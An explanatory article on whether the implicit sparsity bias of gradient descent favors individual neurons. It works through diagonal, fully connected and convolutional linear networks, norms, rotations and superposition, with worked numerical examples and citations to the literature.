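# Does the sparsity bias of gradient descent favor individual neurons?

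## What is a sparsity bias, and why does the basis matter?

Gradient descent is the standard method for training a neural network. It starts from some initial values of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network computes its output from its input, and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the error on a set of training examples fastest. In some simple models, it ends at a solution in which most coordinates are zero, even though the error measure includes no penalty for nonzero coordinates. This tendency is a sparsity bias. A vector is sparse when few of its coordinates are nonzero. Coordinates depend on the choice of axes, so a bias toward sparsity is always relative to particular axes. Researchers who study the inside of language models would like to know whether those axes include the individual neurons, because a network would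 be much easier to interpret if each neuron represented one thing.

### Many perfect fits

Neural networks in practical use often have far more parameters than training examples (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). The training loss, which is the error that training minimizes, then typically has infinitely many minima that fit every example exactly, and the training algorithm determines which one the model reaches (Varma and Hassibi, 2025, *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*).

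Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and target 2. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fits this example exactly, including (0, 1), (2, 0) and (0.4, 0.8). These solutions can give different predictions on other inputs. For example, on the input (1, 0), the model predicts 0 with weights (0, 1) and 2 with weights (2, 0).

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of these solutions rather than others that fit equally well, without a penalty term in the loss that favors them. In the two-weight model, the gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the training input (1, 2), so under gradient descent, weights that start at zero can only move along the line through zero and (1, 2). That line meets the set of perfect fits at (0.4, 0.8), which is also the perfect fit closest to the starting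 point. Vardi gives the general result that, in linear regression, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit closest to its starting point.

Nonlinear networks are harder to describe this simply. Many use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Vardi reports that for a single ReLU neuron, there is no informative function of the weights whose minimum gradient descent always finds. But if training from zero reaches a perfect fit, the weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) attributes the difference from linear models to a data-dependent subset selection with no linear counterpart. Such difficulties are one reason theorists begin with simplified models. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep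 Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) studies one of these, the diagonal linear network, in which each input coordinate has its own weight and that weight is a product of parameters.

### Norms and corners

A norm measures the size of a vector. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among them. Each of these picks out a different point on the line of perfect fits:

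| Weights | L1 norm | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.8 |
| (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The solution (0, 1) has the smallest L1 norm and contains a zero. The solution that gradient descent finds has the smallest L2 norm and uses both weights. The solution with equal weights has the smallest L-infinity norm. The L-infinity norm depends on the axes, as the L1 norm does, but it favors dense vectors, so a norm that depends on the axes does not necessarily favor sparsity.

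Minimizing the L1 norm tends to produce zeros because the vectors with a given L1 norm form a shape with corners on the axes. In the plane, this shape is a square. If the square grows from the origin until it touches the line of perfect fits, it touches the line at a corner, where one coordinate is zero, unless the line is parallel to a side. The vectors with a given L2 norm form a circle, which has no corners, so the point of contact need not lie on an axis. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, used nearly the same picture to explain the lasso, a regression method that caps the L1 norm of the coefficients. His version allows an imperfect fit. Ellipses of equal error expand around the best unconstrained fit until they meet a square of fixed size, sometimes at a corner. In the lasso, the statistician writes the cap into the problem, but a diagonal linear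 network can reach the solution with the smallest L1 norm without an explicit cap if its parameters start close to zero.

### Turning the axes

A basis is the set of axes used to write a vector's coordinates. A rotation replaces one basis with another while keeping all lengths and angles the same (mirror reflections count as rotations here). Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which still has an L2 norm of 1, but its L1 norm rises from 1 to 1.41. In a hundred dimensions, a rotation can turn a vector with a single nonzero coordinate of 1 into one with a hundred coordinates of 0.1, which has the same length but ten times the L1 norm. Whether a vector is sparse therefore depends on the basis in which it is written.

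Rotating the inputs and weights of a linear model together leaves every prediction unchanged, so rotating the data does not in itself make the learning problem harder or easier. A procedure that minimizes the L2 norm learns the same function before and after the rotation, but one that minimizes the L1 norm can learn a different one. For example, suppose the training input is (1, 2) and its target is 2. The perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm has weights (0, 1). Rotating the input by 45 degrees gives (−0.71, 2.12), and the same rule now puts all the weight on the larger coordinate, giving (0, 0.94). In the original axes, these weights are (0.67, 0.67). On the input (1, 0) in those axes, the model learned after the rotation predicts 0.67, while the one learned before it predicts 0.

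*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) defines this formally. An algorithm is rotationally invariant if training on a dataset and predicting on an input x always gives the same answer as training on the rotated dataset and predicting on the rotated x. When the property is stated in terms of the weights, which rotate with the data, the usual word is equivariant. Logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no labels, has the property with an L2 penalty but not with an L1 penalty.

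Lacking rotational invariance can be an advantage. Ng trained both versions on 100 examples with up to 1,000 input coordinates, only one of which was relevant to the label. As the number of coordinates grew, the L1 version's error stayed very low, while the L2 version's error rapidly approached 0.5, the rate of a coin toss. His theorems agree with the experiment. The number of examples the L1 version needs grows logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs, while for any rotationally invariant algorithm it grows at least linearly in the worst case. But the advantage depends on the relevant quantity being one of the given coordinates. A generic rotation of the inputs would spread it over all 1,000 coordinates, and the L1 penalty would then work against the correct answer.

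### Inputs, parameters and neurons

The "basis" of a neural network can mean any of three sets of axes, which are easy to confuse when asking whether a sparsity bias favors neurons. The input coordinates are the quantities that enter the network, such as the brightness of each pixel, and a function is sparse in them if it ignores most of them. The parameters are the individual weights, and a network is sparse in them if most weights are zero. The hidden neurons are the intermediate values that a layer computes between input and output, and sparsity among them usually means that only a few are active on any one input.

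None of these kinds of sparsity guarantees another. A neuron with only two nonzero weights, one on an input that signals cats and one on an input that signals cars, has very sparse parameters but responds to two unrelated things. If cats and cars are rare, it is also inactive nearly all the time. A neuron that detects only a dog's snout may need nonzero weights on hundreds of pixels. A network can also ignore 98 of its 100 inputs while every neuron mixes the remaining two, for instance by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

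Vardi's survey often discusses the difference between a network's parameters and the function they compute. Many parameter settings compute the same function, so a theorem about the size of the parameters does not by itself imply anything about the function. Connecting the two requires a separate argument, whose outcome depends on the architecture.

Ng's list of rotationally invariant algorithms includes ordinary multilayer networks trained by backpropagation, provided that the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. Such a network has no bias toward sparsity in its input coordinates, because the first layer of weights can absorb any rotation of the inputs and a random start makes every orientation equally likely. The hidden layer, however, has what interpretability researchers call a privileged basis. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the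 axes of the layer just before the ReLU generally changes the function. Results about input coordinates cannot show whether training uses that basis.

### Features, neurons and superposition

In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". It is usually represented as a direction in activation space, whose coordinates are the values of a layer's neurons. The exact definition is unsettled. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, require that a feature cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they concede that this is slightly circular. Under this definition, a feature may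 have its own neuron in a larger network but not in the one being studied, so the definition leaves open whether gradient descent favors individual neurons.

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons can arise in two ways, only one of which depends on how the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate this case with two features in a layer of two neurons. If each feature direction lies along a neuron, both neurons are monosemantic. If the two directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Rotating them back makes both neurons monosemantic again. A training procedure biased toward the neuron basis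 would make this correction.

The other source is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, where two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h, equal to the first minus the second. ReLU(h) gives the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, and both readings are correct unless the two features occur together. If each occurs independently on 5% of inputs, that happens on one input in 400. This method depends on the features being rare and on the nonlinearity. A purely linear readout of h never explains more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on rarity in small trained networks with five features and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the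 two most important ones on perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

A plane has only two axes, so no rotation can give each of five directions its own axis. A bias toward the neuron basis could therefore remove polysemanticity that comes from misaligned directions, but could at best reduce the part that comes from superposition. Bereska and Gavves list another possible cause, redundancy that arises from noise during training, such as randomly switching off neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

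Researchers who suspect superposition look for features with tools that do not rely on the neuron axes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. It maps the activation vector h to a longer vector of coefficients z = σ(Uh + b), where σ is a simple nonlinearity such as the ReLU, and then computes the reconstruction Dz + c. Training keeps most entries of z at zero, and the columns of D are the candidate feature directions. The original recipe encourages zeros with an L1 penalty on z, so SAE training also favors sparsity, but through an explicit penalty and along learned axes. A transcoder is a similar wide, sparsely active network, but it is trained to imitate the input-output map of an MLP layer, the part of a language model's block that contains its neurons.

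If training favored the neuron basis strongly enough, one could read a model neuron by neuron, without much of this apparatus. If every neuron were monosemantic, Bereska and Gavves write, fully describing a network would be as tractable as describing each neuron and its connections. SAEs can take far more work. According to Shi and colleagues, Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Even with enough compute, the researcher has to choose the size of the dictionary, and separate training runs can return different dictionaries for the same model. The architecture fixes the number of neurons and their axes before training begins, so two people who examine the same network examine the same neurons.

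## Why do diagonal linear networks find sparse solutions?

A diagonal linear network can represent the same functions as linear regression. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, but training adjusts the factors of each weight instead of the weight itself. In the simplest version, each input coordinate has one hidden unit with an incoming weight aᵢ and an outgoing weight bᵢ, so wᵢ = aᵢbᵢ. The factors change the path that gradient descent takes, and therefore which perfect fit it reaches. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) worked out which fit gradient descent reaches for every starting size of the weights.

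Woodworth and colleagues first simplify the network. If aᵢ and bᵢ start with the same absolute value, their absolute values stay equal throughout training and neither changes sign, so one number can represent both, and wᵢ is plus or minus its square. Because wᵢ could then never change sign, they give each coordinate two numbers and set wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same positive value α, so each wᵢ starts at zero but can move in either direction. If the uᵢ and vᵢ started at zero, their gradients would be zero and they would never change.

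### From the gradient to the weights

Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors, and training follows gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For each coordinate i, let cᵢ be the sum over training examples of the i-th input times the remaining error (the target minus the prediction). It is positive when raising wᵢ would reduce the loss. Gradient flow then gives

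duᵢ/dt = 2cᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = −2cᵢvᵢ.

Both quantities change in proportion to their current size, like a bank balance under an interest rate that varies over time. The solutions are exponentials. If Cᵢ is the total of cᵢ accumulated since the start of training, then

uᵢ = α exp(2Cᵢ) and vᵢ = α exp(−2Cᵢ).

The product uᵢvᵢ therefore equals α² at every moment. Subtracting the squares gives

wᵢ = α² [exp(4Cᵢ) − exp(−4Cᵢ)] = 2α² sinh(4Cᵢ),

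where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, sinh(z) = (exp(z) − exp(−z))/2. Applying its inverse, arcsinh, to both sides gives

arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²) = 4Cᵢ.

Each example's error has the same value in every cᵢ, so the vector (C₁, C₂, …) is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. In ordinary regression started from zero, the weight vector itself is such a sum, so the two-weight model in the previous section could move only along the line through (1, 2). In the diagonal network, the weights form such a sum only after arcsinh is applied to each one separately.

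### The function that training minimizes

This is enough to identify the solution. Consider any smooth convex function Q of the weights, and look for its minimum among the perfect fits. At that minimum, moving along the set of perfect fits cannot lower Q, so the gradient of Q must be perpendicular to the set. The vectors perpendicular to the set are exactly the weighted sums of the training inputs. Conversely, because Q is convex, any perfect fit at which the gradient of Q is such a sum is a minimum. The solution of gradient flow therefore minimizes the function whose slope in each coordinate is arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²). Integrating that slope gives

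Q(w) = Σᵢ [ wᵢ arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²) − √(wᵢ² + 4α⁴) + 2α² ].

Woodworth and colleagues prove this assuming that training reaches a perfect fit. Q describes where the training dynamics end and is not a term added to the loss.

The shape of Q depends on α. When α is large, wᵢ/2α² is close to zero, where arcsinh(z) is approximately z. The slope is then proportional to wᵢ, so Q is proportional to the sum of squared weights, and the network finds the perfect fit with the smallest L2 norm, as ordinary regression does. When α is small, arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²) has the sign of wᵢ and a magnitude of approximately ln(|wᵢ|/α²), which equals ln(1/α²) + ln|wᵢ|. As α shrinks, the first term, which is the same for every coordinate, outgrows the second. The relative difference in slope between nonzero weights therefore shrinks toward zero, and Q behaves more like the L1 norm, whose slope has the same magnitude at every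 nonzero weight. At α = 0.01, for example, the slope is 6.2 at a weight of 0.05 and 8.5 at a weight of 0.5. Under the squared L2 norm, it would be ten times as steep at the larger weight.

Woodworth and colleagues call the small-α limit the rich regime and the large-α limit the kernel regime, because at large α the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. They credit the L1 limit to earlier work by Gunasekar and colleagues and contribute the formula for intermediate values of α.

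### Why large weights outrun small ones

The same equations show what happens during training. Since wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and uᵢvᵢ = α², each weight moves at the speed

dwᵢ/dt = 4cᵢ √(wᵢ² + 4α⁴).

In ordinary regression, dwᵢ/dt would be cᵢ, but here cᵢ is multiplied by the square root. If α is small, the multiplier is about 2α² for a weight near zero, which hardly moves, and close to the weight's own size for one that has already grown. A weight that is slightly larger than the others therefore grows faster, and it can fit the data while they are still near zero. Once the errors are gone, every cᵢ is zero, so the other weights stay near zero. If α is large, the multiplier is about 2α² for every weight, so none can accelerate past the others.

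The multiplier is also the reciprocal of the second derivative of Q. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko et al., 2021) calls this structure infinitesimal mirror descent and shows that earlier exact results of this type for the squared loss all depend on it. It requires the multiplier to be the reciprocal of some function's second derivative, and this condition fails even for fully connected linear networks.

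With a single training example, x = (1, 2) and y = 1, the network fits perfectly when w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The second input is twice the first, so C₂ is always twice C₁, and u₂/α is always the square of u₁/α. With α = 0.01, u₂ grows about 70-fold, to 0.70, while u₁ grows about 8-fold, to 0.08. Squaring these gives w₂ ≈ 0.496 and w₁ ≈ 0.007. With α = 0.0001, u₂ grows about 7,000-fold and u₁ only about 84-fold, so w₁ ends below 0.0001. As α approaches zero, the weights approach (0, 0.5), the perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm.

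With α = 10, by contrast, u₂ only has to rise from 10 to 10.01 while v₂ falls from 10 to 9.99 to produce a weight of 0.4. Growth in proportion to size makes little difference when the sizes barely change. The network finds (0.2, 0.4), the fit with the smallest L2 norm.

### The same data on rotated axes

Suppose we rotate the input so that (1, 2) becomes (2.24, 0), which has the same length, and train a new network on it. The second input is zero, so c₂ is always zero, u₂ and v₂ stay at α, and the second weight stays at zero. The first weight has to reach 1/2.24 ≈ 0.447. Rotating the solution (0.447, 0) back to the original axes gives (0.2, 0.4).

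| Starting value α | Weights learned from (1, 2) | Weights learned from (2.24, 0), in the original axes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.199, 0.400) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| 0.1 | (0.067, 0.467) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| 0.01 | (0.007, 0.496) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| limit of zero | (0, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.4) |

Both networks fit the example perfectly and, for small α, both put all their weight on one coordinate of the axes they were trained in. But they compute different functions. On the input (1, 0) in the original axes, the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 0.2. On (0, 1), they predict 0.5 and 0.4. The rotation therefore hurts if the true rule ignores the first input and helps if the true rule is (0.2, 0.4).

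For very small α, the network puts all its weight on the axis closest to the input, so different rotations of the axes can produce any perfect fit strictly between (−0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2).

The arcsinh in the derivation makes the result depend on the choice of basis. It acts on each coordinate separately because, in this architecture, uᵢ and vᵢ touch only the i-th input. Applying it before or after reordering the axes or flipping their signs gives the same result, but this is not true for a general rotation. When α is large, the dependence on the basis is weak, because the arguments of arcsinh are small. For small arguments arcsinh is nearly the identity, which commutes with every rotation. The first row of the table is already close to that limit.

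### How small does the start have to be?

When few inputs matter, the L1 solution needs fewer examples than the L2 solution, the same advantage Ng found for an explicit L1 penalty. According to Woodworth and colleagues, learning a rule with r nonzero weights among d inputs takes on the order of r log d examples for the L1 solution and d for the L2 solution. In their simulations, the starting size α has to be extremely small when the number of examples is close to the minimum that suffices for the L1 solution, but a much larger α also works with slightly more examples.

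Their theoretical guarantee requires a much smaller α. A moderately large α is enough to come close to the L2 solution, but they prove closeness to the L1 solution only when α is exponentially small in the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs and a solution whose L1 norm is about 2.2, the result guarantees that the network's L1 norm is within 10% of the minimum only if α is below roughly 10^−1900. They also prove that Q cannot resemble the L1 norm for all weight vectors at once unless α is very small.

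Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, show that the network's solution can be close to the L1 solution even when Q is still a poor approximation of the L1 norm. For a fixed dataset with a unique L1 solution, they prove matching upper and lower bounds on the distance between the two solutions. In a two-layer network, this distance shrinks in proportion to α^(2(1 − ϱ)), where ϱ depends on the data and satisfies 0 ≤ ϱ < 1. Moving away from the L1 solution while keeping the fit perfect can lower the L1 norm on the coordinates that solution uses, but raises it on the coordinates it leaves at zero. ϱ is the largest possible ratio of the fall to the rise, so it is close to 1 when another perfect fit has nearly the same L1 norm as the L1 solution.

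With one example and two inputs, ϱ is the smaller input divided by the larger. For the input (1, 2), ϱ is 0.5 and the distance is proportional to α, as the table shows. For (1, 1.1), ϱ is 0.91 and the distance shrinks only as α to the power 0.18. The L1 solution for a target of 1 is (0, 0.91), but the network finds (0.29, 0.65) with α = 0.01 and (0.07, 0.85) even with α = 10⁻⁶. When two inputs are nearly equal, their weights grow at nearly equal rates, so α must be very small for one weight to get far ahead of the other.

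Deeper networks can reach the sparse solution without as small an α. Woodworth and colleagues also study networks with D layers, in which wᵢ = uᵢᴰ − vᵢᴰ. If every factor starts at the same α, the limits at any depth are still the L1 solution for small α and the L2 solution for large α. They found this surprising because explicitly penalizing the sum of squares of the factors amounts to penalizing |wᵢ| raised to the power 2/D, which favors sparsity more strongly as the network deepens. Gradient flow on the squared loss has no such effect in the limit, so its implicit bias is not simply a preference for small parameters. In classification, the weights grow without bound and the starting point stops affecting the limit. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) prove in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* that the exponent 2/D does appear in this case, under conditions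 on the start and on convergence.

In regression, depth changes how quickly the network approaches the L1 solution as the initialization shrinks. For three or more layers, Matt and Stöger find that the distance to that solution is proportional to αᴰ, the initial size of each product, and that ϱ affects only the constant. In the (1, 1.1) example, a three-layer network whose products start at 10⁻⁴ finds about (0.04, 0.87), while the two-layer network with the same initial product size found (0.29, 0.65).

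Matt and Stöger also tested their bounds on random data with 300 inputs, 60 examples and a true rule with five nonzero weights. They computed the solutions with mirror descent on the weights, which has the same limit as the network, so the experiment tests the formulas more than it tests network training. Without noise in the targets, the two-layer solutions approached the L1 solution quickly. With noise, the L1 solution needed many more coordinates to fit every example, ϱ came close to 1, and convergence was slow. With 3% noise, networks with three or more layers and practical starting sizes estimated the true rule about as well as the L1 solution did, but the two-layer solution did not, even at 10⁻⁷, the smallest starting size they mention.

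Training takes longer when the initialization scale α is small, because all the weights start near a point where the gradient vanishes. The time needed to leave that point grows with the logarithm of 1/α in a two-layer network, but in proportion to 1/α in a three-layer network. The added depth that improves the solution therefore also makes training slower when α is very small.

### The shape of the initialization

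Woodworth and colleagues also let the starting values differ between coordinates, so that uᵢ and vᵢ start at αpᵢ. For large α, the network then minimizes Σᵢ wᵢ²/pᵢ², a weighted L2 norm that penalizes weight less on coordinates with larger starting values. Like the L-infinity norm, it depends on the choice of axes but doesn't favor sparsity. For very small α in a two-layer network, the pᵢ no longer matter and the network minimizes the plain L1 norm.

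Azulay and colleagues let the two factors of each product start at different values, a and b, and find that the network reaches the same solution as one with equal factors whose α² is the average of a² and b². The product ab can therefore be tiny while the network is far from the L1 regime. If a = 1 and b = 10⁻⁶, the effective α is 0.71, and on the (1, 2) example the network finds about (0.197, 0.401), almost the L2 solution. Equal factors of 0.001 have the same product but lead to (0.0007, 0.4996). Training barely changes the large factor in the unequal network and mostly adjusts the small one, so the model is close to ordinary regression. In their simulations with 1,000 inputs and 100 examples, the error on a sparse rule also rises as the imbalance between layers grows, even for very small products.

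With three or more layers, differences in the coordinates' initial sizes affect the solution even in the limit of small α. Yun and colleagues analyze networks with D layers in which all layers but the last start at αpᵢ and the last starts at zero. As α goes to zero, the network finds the solution that minimizes Σᵢ |wᵢ|/pᵢ^(D−2). For two layers, the exponent is zero and this is the plain L1 norm. For three layers, a coordinate that starts twice as large has half the penalty per unit of weight. On the (1, 2) example, the penalty is 0.5/p₂ for the solution (0, 0.5) and 1/p₁ for the solution (1, 0). A three-layer network whose first coordinate starts more than twice as large as its second therefore finds (1, 0), which is just as sparse but uses the first input instead of the second.

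### Finite steps and noise

Actual training takes steps of finite size η, so the product uᵢvᵢ no longer stays constant. One step multiplies uᵢ by 1 + 2ηcᵢ and vᵢ by 1 − 2ηcᵢ, so it multiplies their product by 1 − 4η²cᵢ². If the steps are small enough to keep both factors positive, the product can only shrink. For example, a step with 2ηcᵢ = 0.1 shrinks it by 1%. Since the product plays the role of α² in the formula for Q, finite steps act like a smaller initialization and strengthen the preference for the L1 solution. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a random subset of the examples, so cᵢ also fluctuates from step to step. These fluctuations add to the shrinkage because it depends on cᵢ².

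Matt and Stöger summarize results showing that adding random noise to the labels, combining large steps with stochastic gradient descent, and normalizing the weights all reduce the effective starting value in diagonal networks. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* extends the analysis of gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent to any number of layers. The limit again minimizes a function like Q, but with the starting value replaced by one that depends on the step sizes and the whole training path. The resulting error is proportional to the step size, whereas an earlier analysis of deep networks needed exponentially small steps. The correction can differ between coordinates, and the paper relates the solution to a weighted L1 norm.

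### Infinitesimal initialization

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, trace the whole of training in the limit of infinitely small initial weights. Building on a 2023 result by Pesme and Flammarion, they show that the weights leave zero one at a time. Each coordinate must travel some distance before its weight becomes noticeable. The distance depends on the initial values of its factors, and its speed is its current cᵢ. The coordinate with the shortest travel time leaves zero first. The network then quickly adjusts all the weights that have left zero to fit the data as well as possible without changing their signs. A weight can't change sign at this stage because it would have to pass back through the tiny starting region, which takes far longer. The adjustment changes the speeds, and the coordinates still at zero continue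 from where they were.

One of their datasets has two examples with four inputs each, (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0) with target 1 and (0.5, 1, 0.1, 0.7) with target 0. For an ordinary two-layer network, all distances equal 1, and the steps are short enough to follow by hand:

| Stage | Coordinate that escapes | Weights after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | (0.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | third | (0, 0, 1.4, 0) |
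| 3 | fourth | (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20) |

The initial speeds are 1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0, so the first coordinate escapes first. By then the third has covered 0.7 of the distance it needs to escape. Its speed drops to 0.1, but with only 0.3 left to cover, it escapes before the second and fourth, which now move faster but have further to go. If the first and third weights were both free to take any value, the best fit would make the first negative. Since it cannot cross zero, it returns to zero and the third remains. The solution in the last row fits both examples and has an L1 norm of 1.63, the smallest of any perfect fit. The coordinate that escapes first can therefore drop out of the final solution, so the process is not simply greedy.

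When the distances differ, the final solution minimizes a modified L1 norm, which multiplies the size of each weight by its coordinate's distance. This multiplier can also differ between positive and negative weights. The ordinary two-layer network still minimizes the plain L1 norm, but some other two-layer designs do not, and neither do networks with three or more layers and general starting directions. For example, if the first coordinate's weight is 2a₁b₁ instead of a₁b₁, its distance is halved. On the same dataset, the minimum then moves to (1.0, 0, 0, −0.71). This solution has a slightly larger ordinary L1 norm, 1.71, but its modified norm is only 1.21. The network still uses two inputs, but they are now the first and fourth instead of the third and fourth.

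Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that starting from infinitely small weights is not practical. They approximated this in an experiment by starting the weights at a scale of 10⁻⁶⁰, which required a high-precision arithmetic library. The values at which training paused matched those of their step-by-step procedure. Their theory also assumes gradient flow, but the experiment used gradient descent with a step size of 0.1.

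In two dimensions, the modified norm stretches the square from the previous section along the input axes, by different amounts in different directions, without rotating it. Its corners stay on those axes, so details of the initialization can change which inputs a diagonal network selects, but the architecture still determines the axes along which it selects them.

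## Which basis do other linear networks prefer?

A diagonal linear network selects along the input axes because each of its parameters acts on a single input. Other linear networks can compute the same functions but connect their parameters to the inputs differently, so gradient descent reaches different solutions. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, analyzed two such designs. In a fully connected linear network, every unit in a layer receives every value from the layer before. In a convolutional network, the units of a layer share one set of weights, the filter, and each unit applies it to a shifted copy of the input. Gunasekar and colleagues made the filter as wide as the input and let it wrap around at the ends.

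### The same functions, wired differently

When a linear model can solve a classification problem perfectly, the weights grow without bound during training, so training selects a direction for the weight vector and not a point. One standard choice is the L2 maximum-margin direction, which is the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Measuring length with another norm can give a different direction.

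Fully connected networks of any depth reach the L2 maximum-margin direction, as plain logistic regression does. A full-width convolutional network with D layers instead favors weight vectors with a small sum of |ŵₖ|^(2/D), where the ŵₖ are the Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the waves that add up to the weight vector. Diagonal networks have the same penalty in classification, but it applies to inputs instead of waves. The convolutional network's learned weights therefore consist of a few waves, each of which can spread over every input.

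These theorems assume that the loss reaches zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. When the convolutional network has more than two layers, they show only that it ends at a stationary point of the penalty, which may not be its minimum. Yun and colleagues later removed some of the assumptions. They also claimed to have removed the one about the gradients, but withdrew that claim after finding an error in their proof.

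Each network's penalty follows from the smallest sum of squared parameters that can produce a given weight vector w. This sum matters because, in this classification setting, gradient descent approaches a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the sum of squared parameters while still separating the data. In a two-layer diagonal network, wᵢ = aᵢbᵢ, and aᵢ² + bᵢ² is at least 2|wᵢ|, so the smallest sum is twice the L1 norm of w. In a two-layer fully connected network, w = Ab for a matrix A and a vector b. The length of Ab is at most the length of b times the square root of the sum of A's squared entries, so the smallest sum is twice the L2 norm of w. For the convolutional network, the Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, one coefficient at a time. The network is therefore a diagonal network in Fourier coordinates, and its smallest sum is twice the L1 norm of the Fourier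 coefficients of w.

### The (1, 2) example again

In regression, the solution depends on the initial weights, as it did for diagonal networks, but the three designs still reach different solutions when those weights are small. Yun and colleagues write any two-layer linear network as aᵀM(x)b, where a and b are the parameters of the two layers and M(x) is a matrix built from the input according to the network's wiring. Any matrix acts as a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation, and the amounts of stretch are its singular values. With a single training example, the parameters' component along each singular direction grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the singular value. If the initial weights are small enough, nearly the whole solution lies along the direction with the largest singular value.

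For the input (1, 2) with target 1, this gives:

| Architecture | Singular values of M(x) | Norm minimized from a very small start | Weights found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2.24, 2.24 | L2 norm | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Diagonal | 2, 1 | L1 norm | (0, 0.5) |
| Full-width convolutional | 3, 1 | L1 norm of the Fourier coefficients | (0.33, 0.33) |

The diagonal network's singular values are the sizes of the inputs, so training favors the larger input. In the fully connected network, the singular values all equal the length of the input vector, so no direction grows faster than another and the solution points along that vector. In two dimensions, the Fourier coefficients of the weights are their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The solution (0.33, 0.33) has a difference of zero, so it has only one nonzero coefficient. Taking these sums and differences is a 45-degree change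 of axes, so the convolutional network learns from the original data what a diagonal network learns after a 45-degree rotation.

Yun and colleagues tested the predictions by running gradient descent with small steps. They started the three networks from identical weight vectors, and each ended close to its own predicted solution.

The simple description fails for practical convolutional networks, whose filters are much narrower than the input. Yun and colleagues work out the case of a two-layer network trained on a single example. For the input (2, 1, 0, 0) with a positive label, a filter of width 1 leads to weights in the direction (2, 1, 0, 0), the L2 solution. A filter of width 2 leads to (5, 4, 1, 2), a smoothed version of the input, and a full-width filter leads to (1, 1, 1, 1), a single wave of frequency zero. For widths between 1 and the full input, they found it difficult to express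 the bias through any commonly used norm.

### Low rank without axes

A linear network with several outputs learns a weight matrix with one row per output. For two-layer fully connected networks of this kind, Gunasekar and colleagues conclude from earlier work that the implicit bias in classification is toward a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Yun and colleagues cite a similar result for regression, which holds as the initial weights shrink to zero, under restrictive conditions on the data and the initialization.

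The nuclear norm is the L1 norm of the singular values, so minimizing it tends to make many of them zero. A matrix with few nonzero singular values has low rank, so its outputs depend on only a few combinations of the inputs. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* by training a product of two 20-by-20 matrices to match 20% of the entries of a rank-two matrix. The product could have had any rank up to 20, but only two of its singular values grew, to about the correct sizes, and the rest stayed near zero.

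This bias is toward a form of sparsity that does not depend on the choice of axes. A two-by-two matrix with a single entry of 1 and three zeros has singular values 1 and 0. Rotating its inputs and outputs by 45 degrees gives a matrix whose four entries are all 0.5, with the same singular values. Both matrices therefore have a nuclear norm of 1, although the first has three zeros and the second has none. The identity matrix has two zeros, but its nuclear norm is 2.

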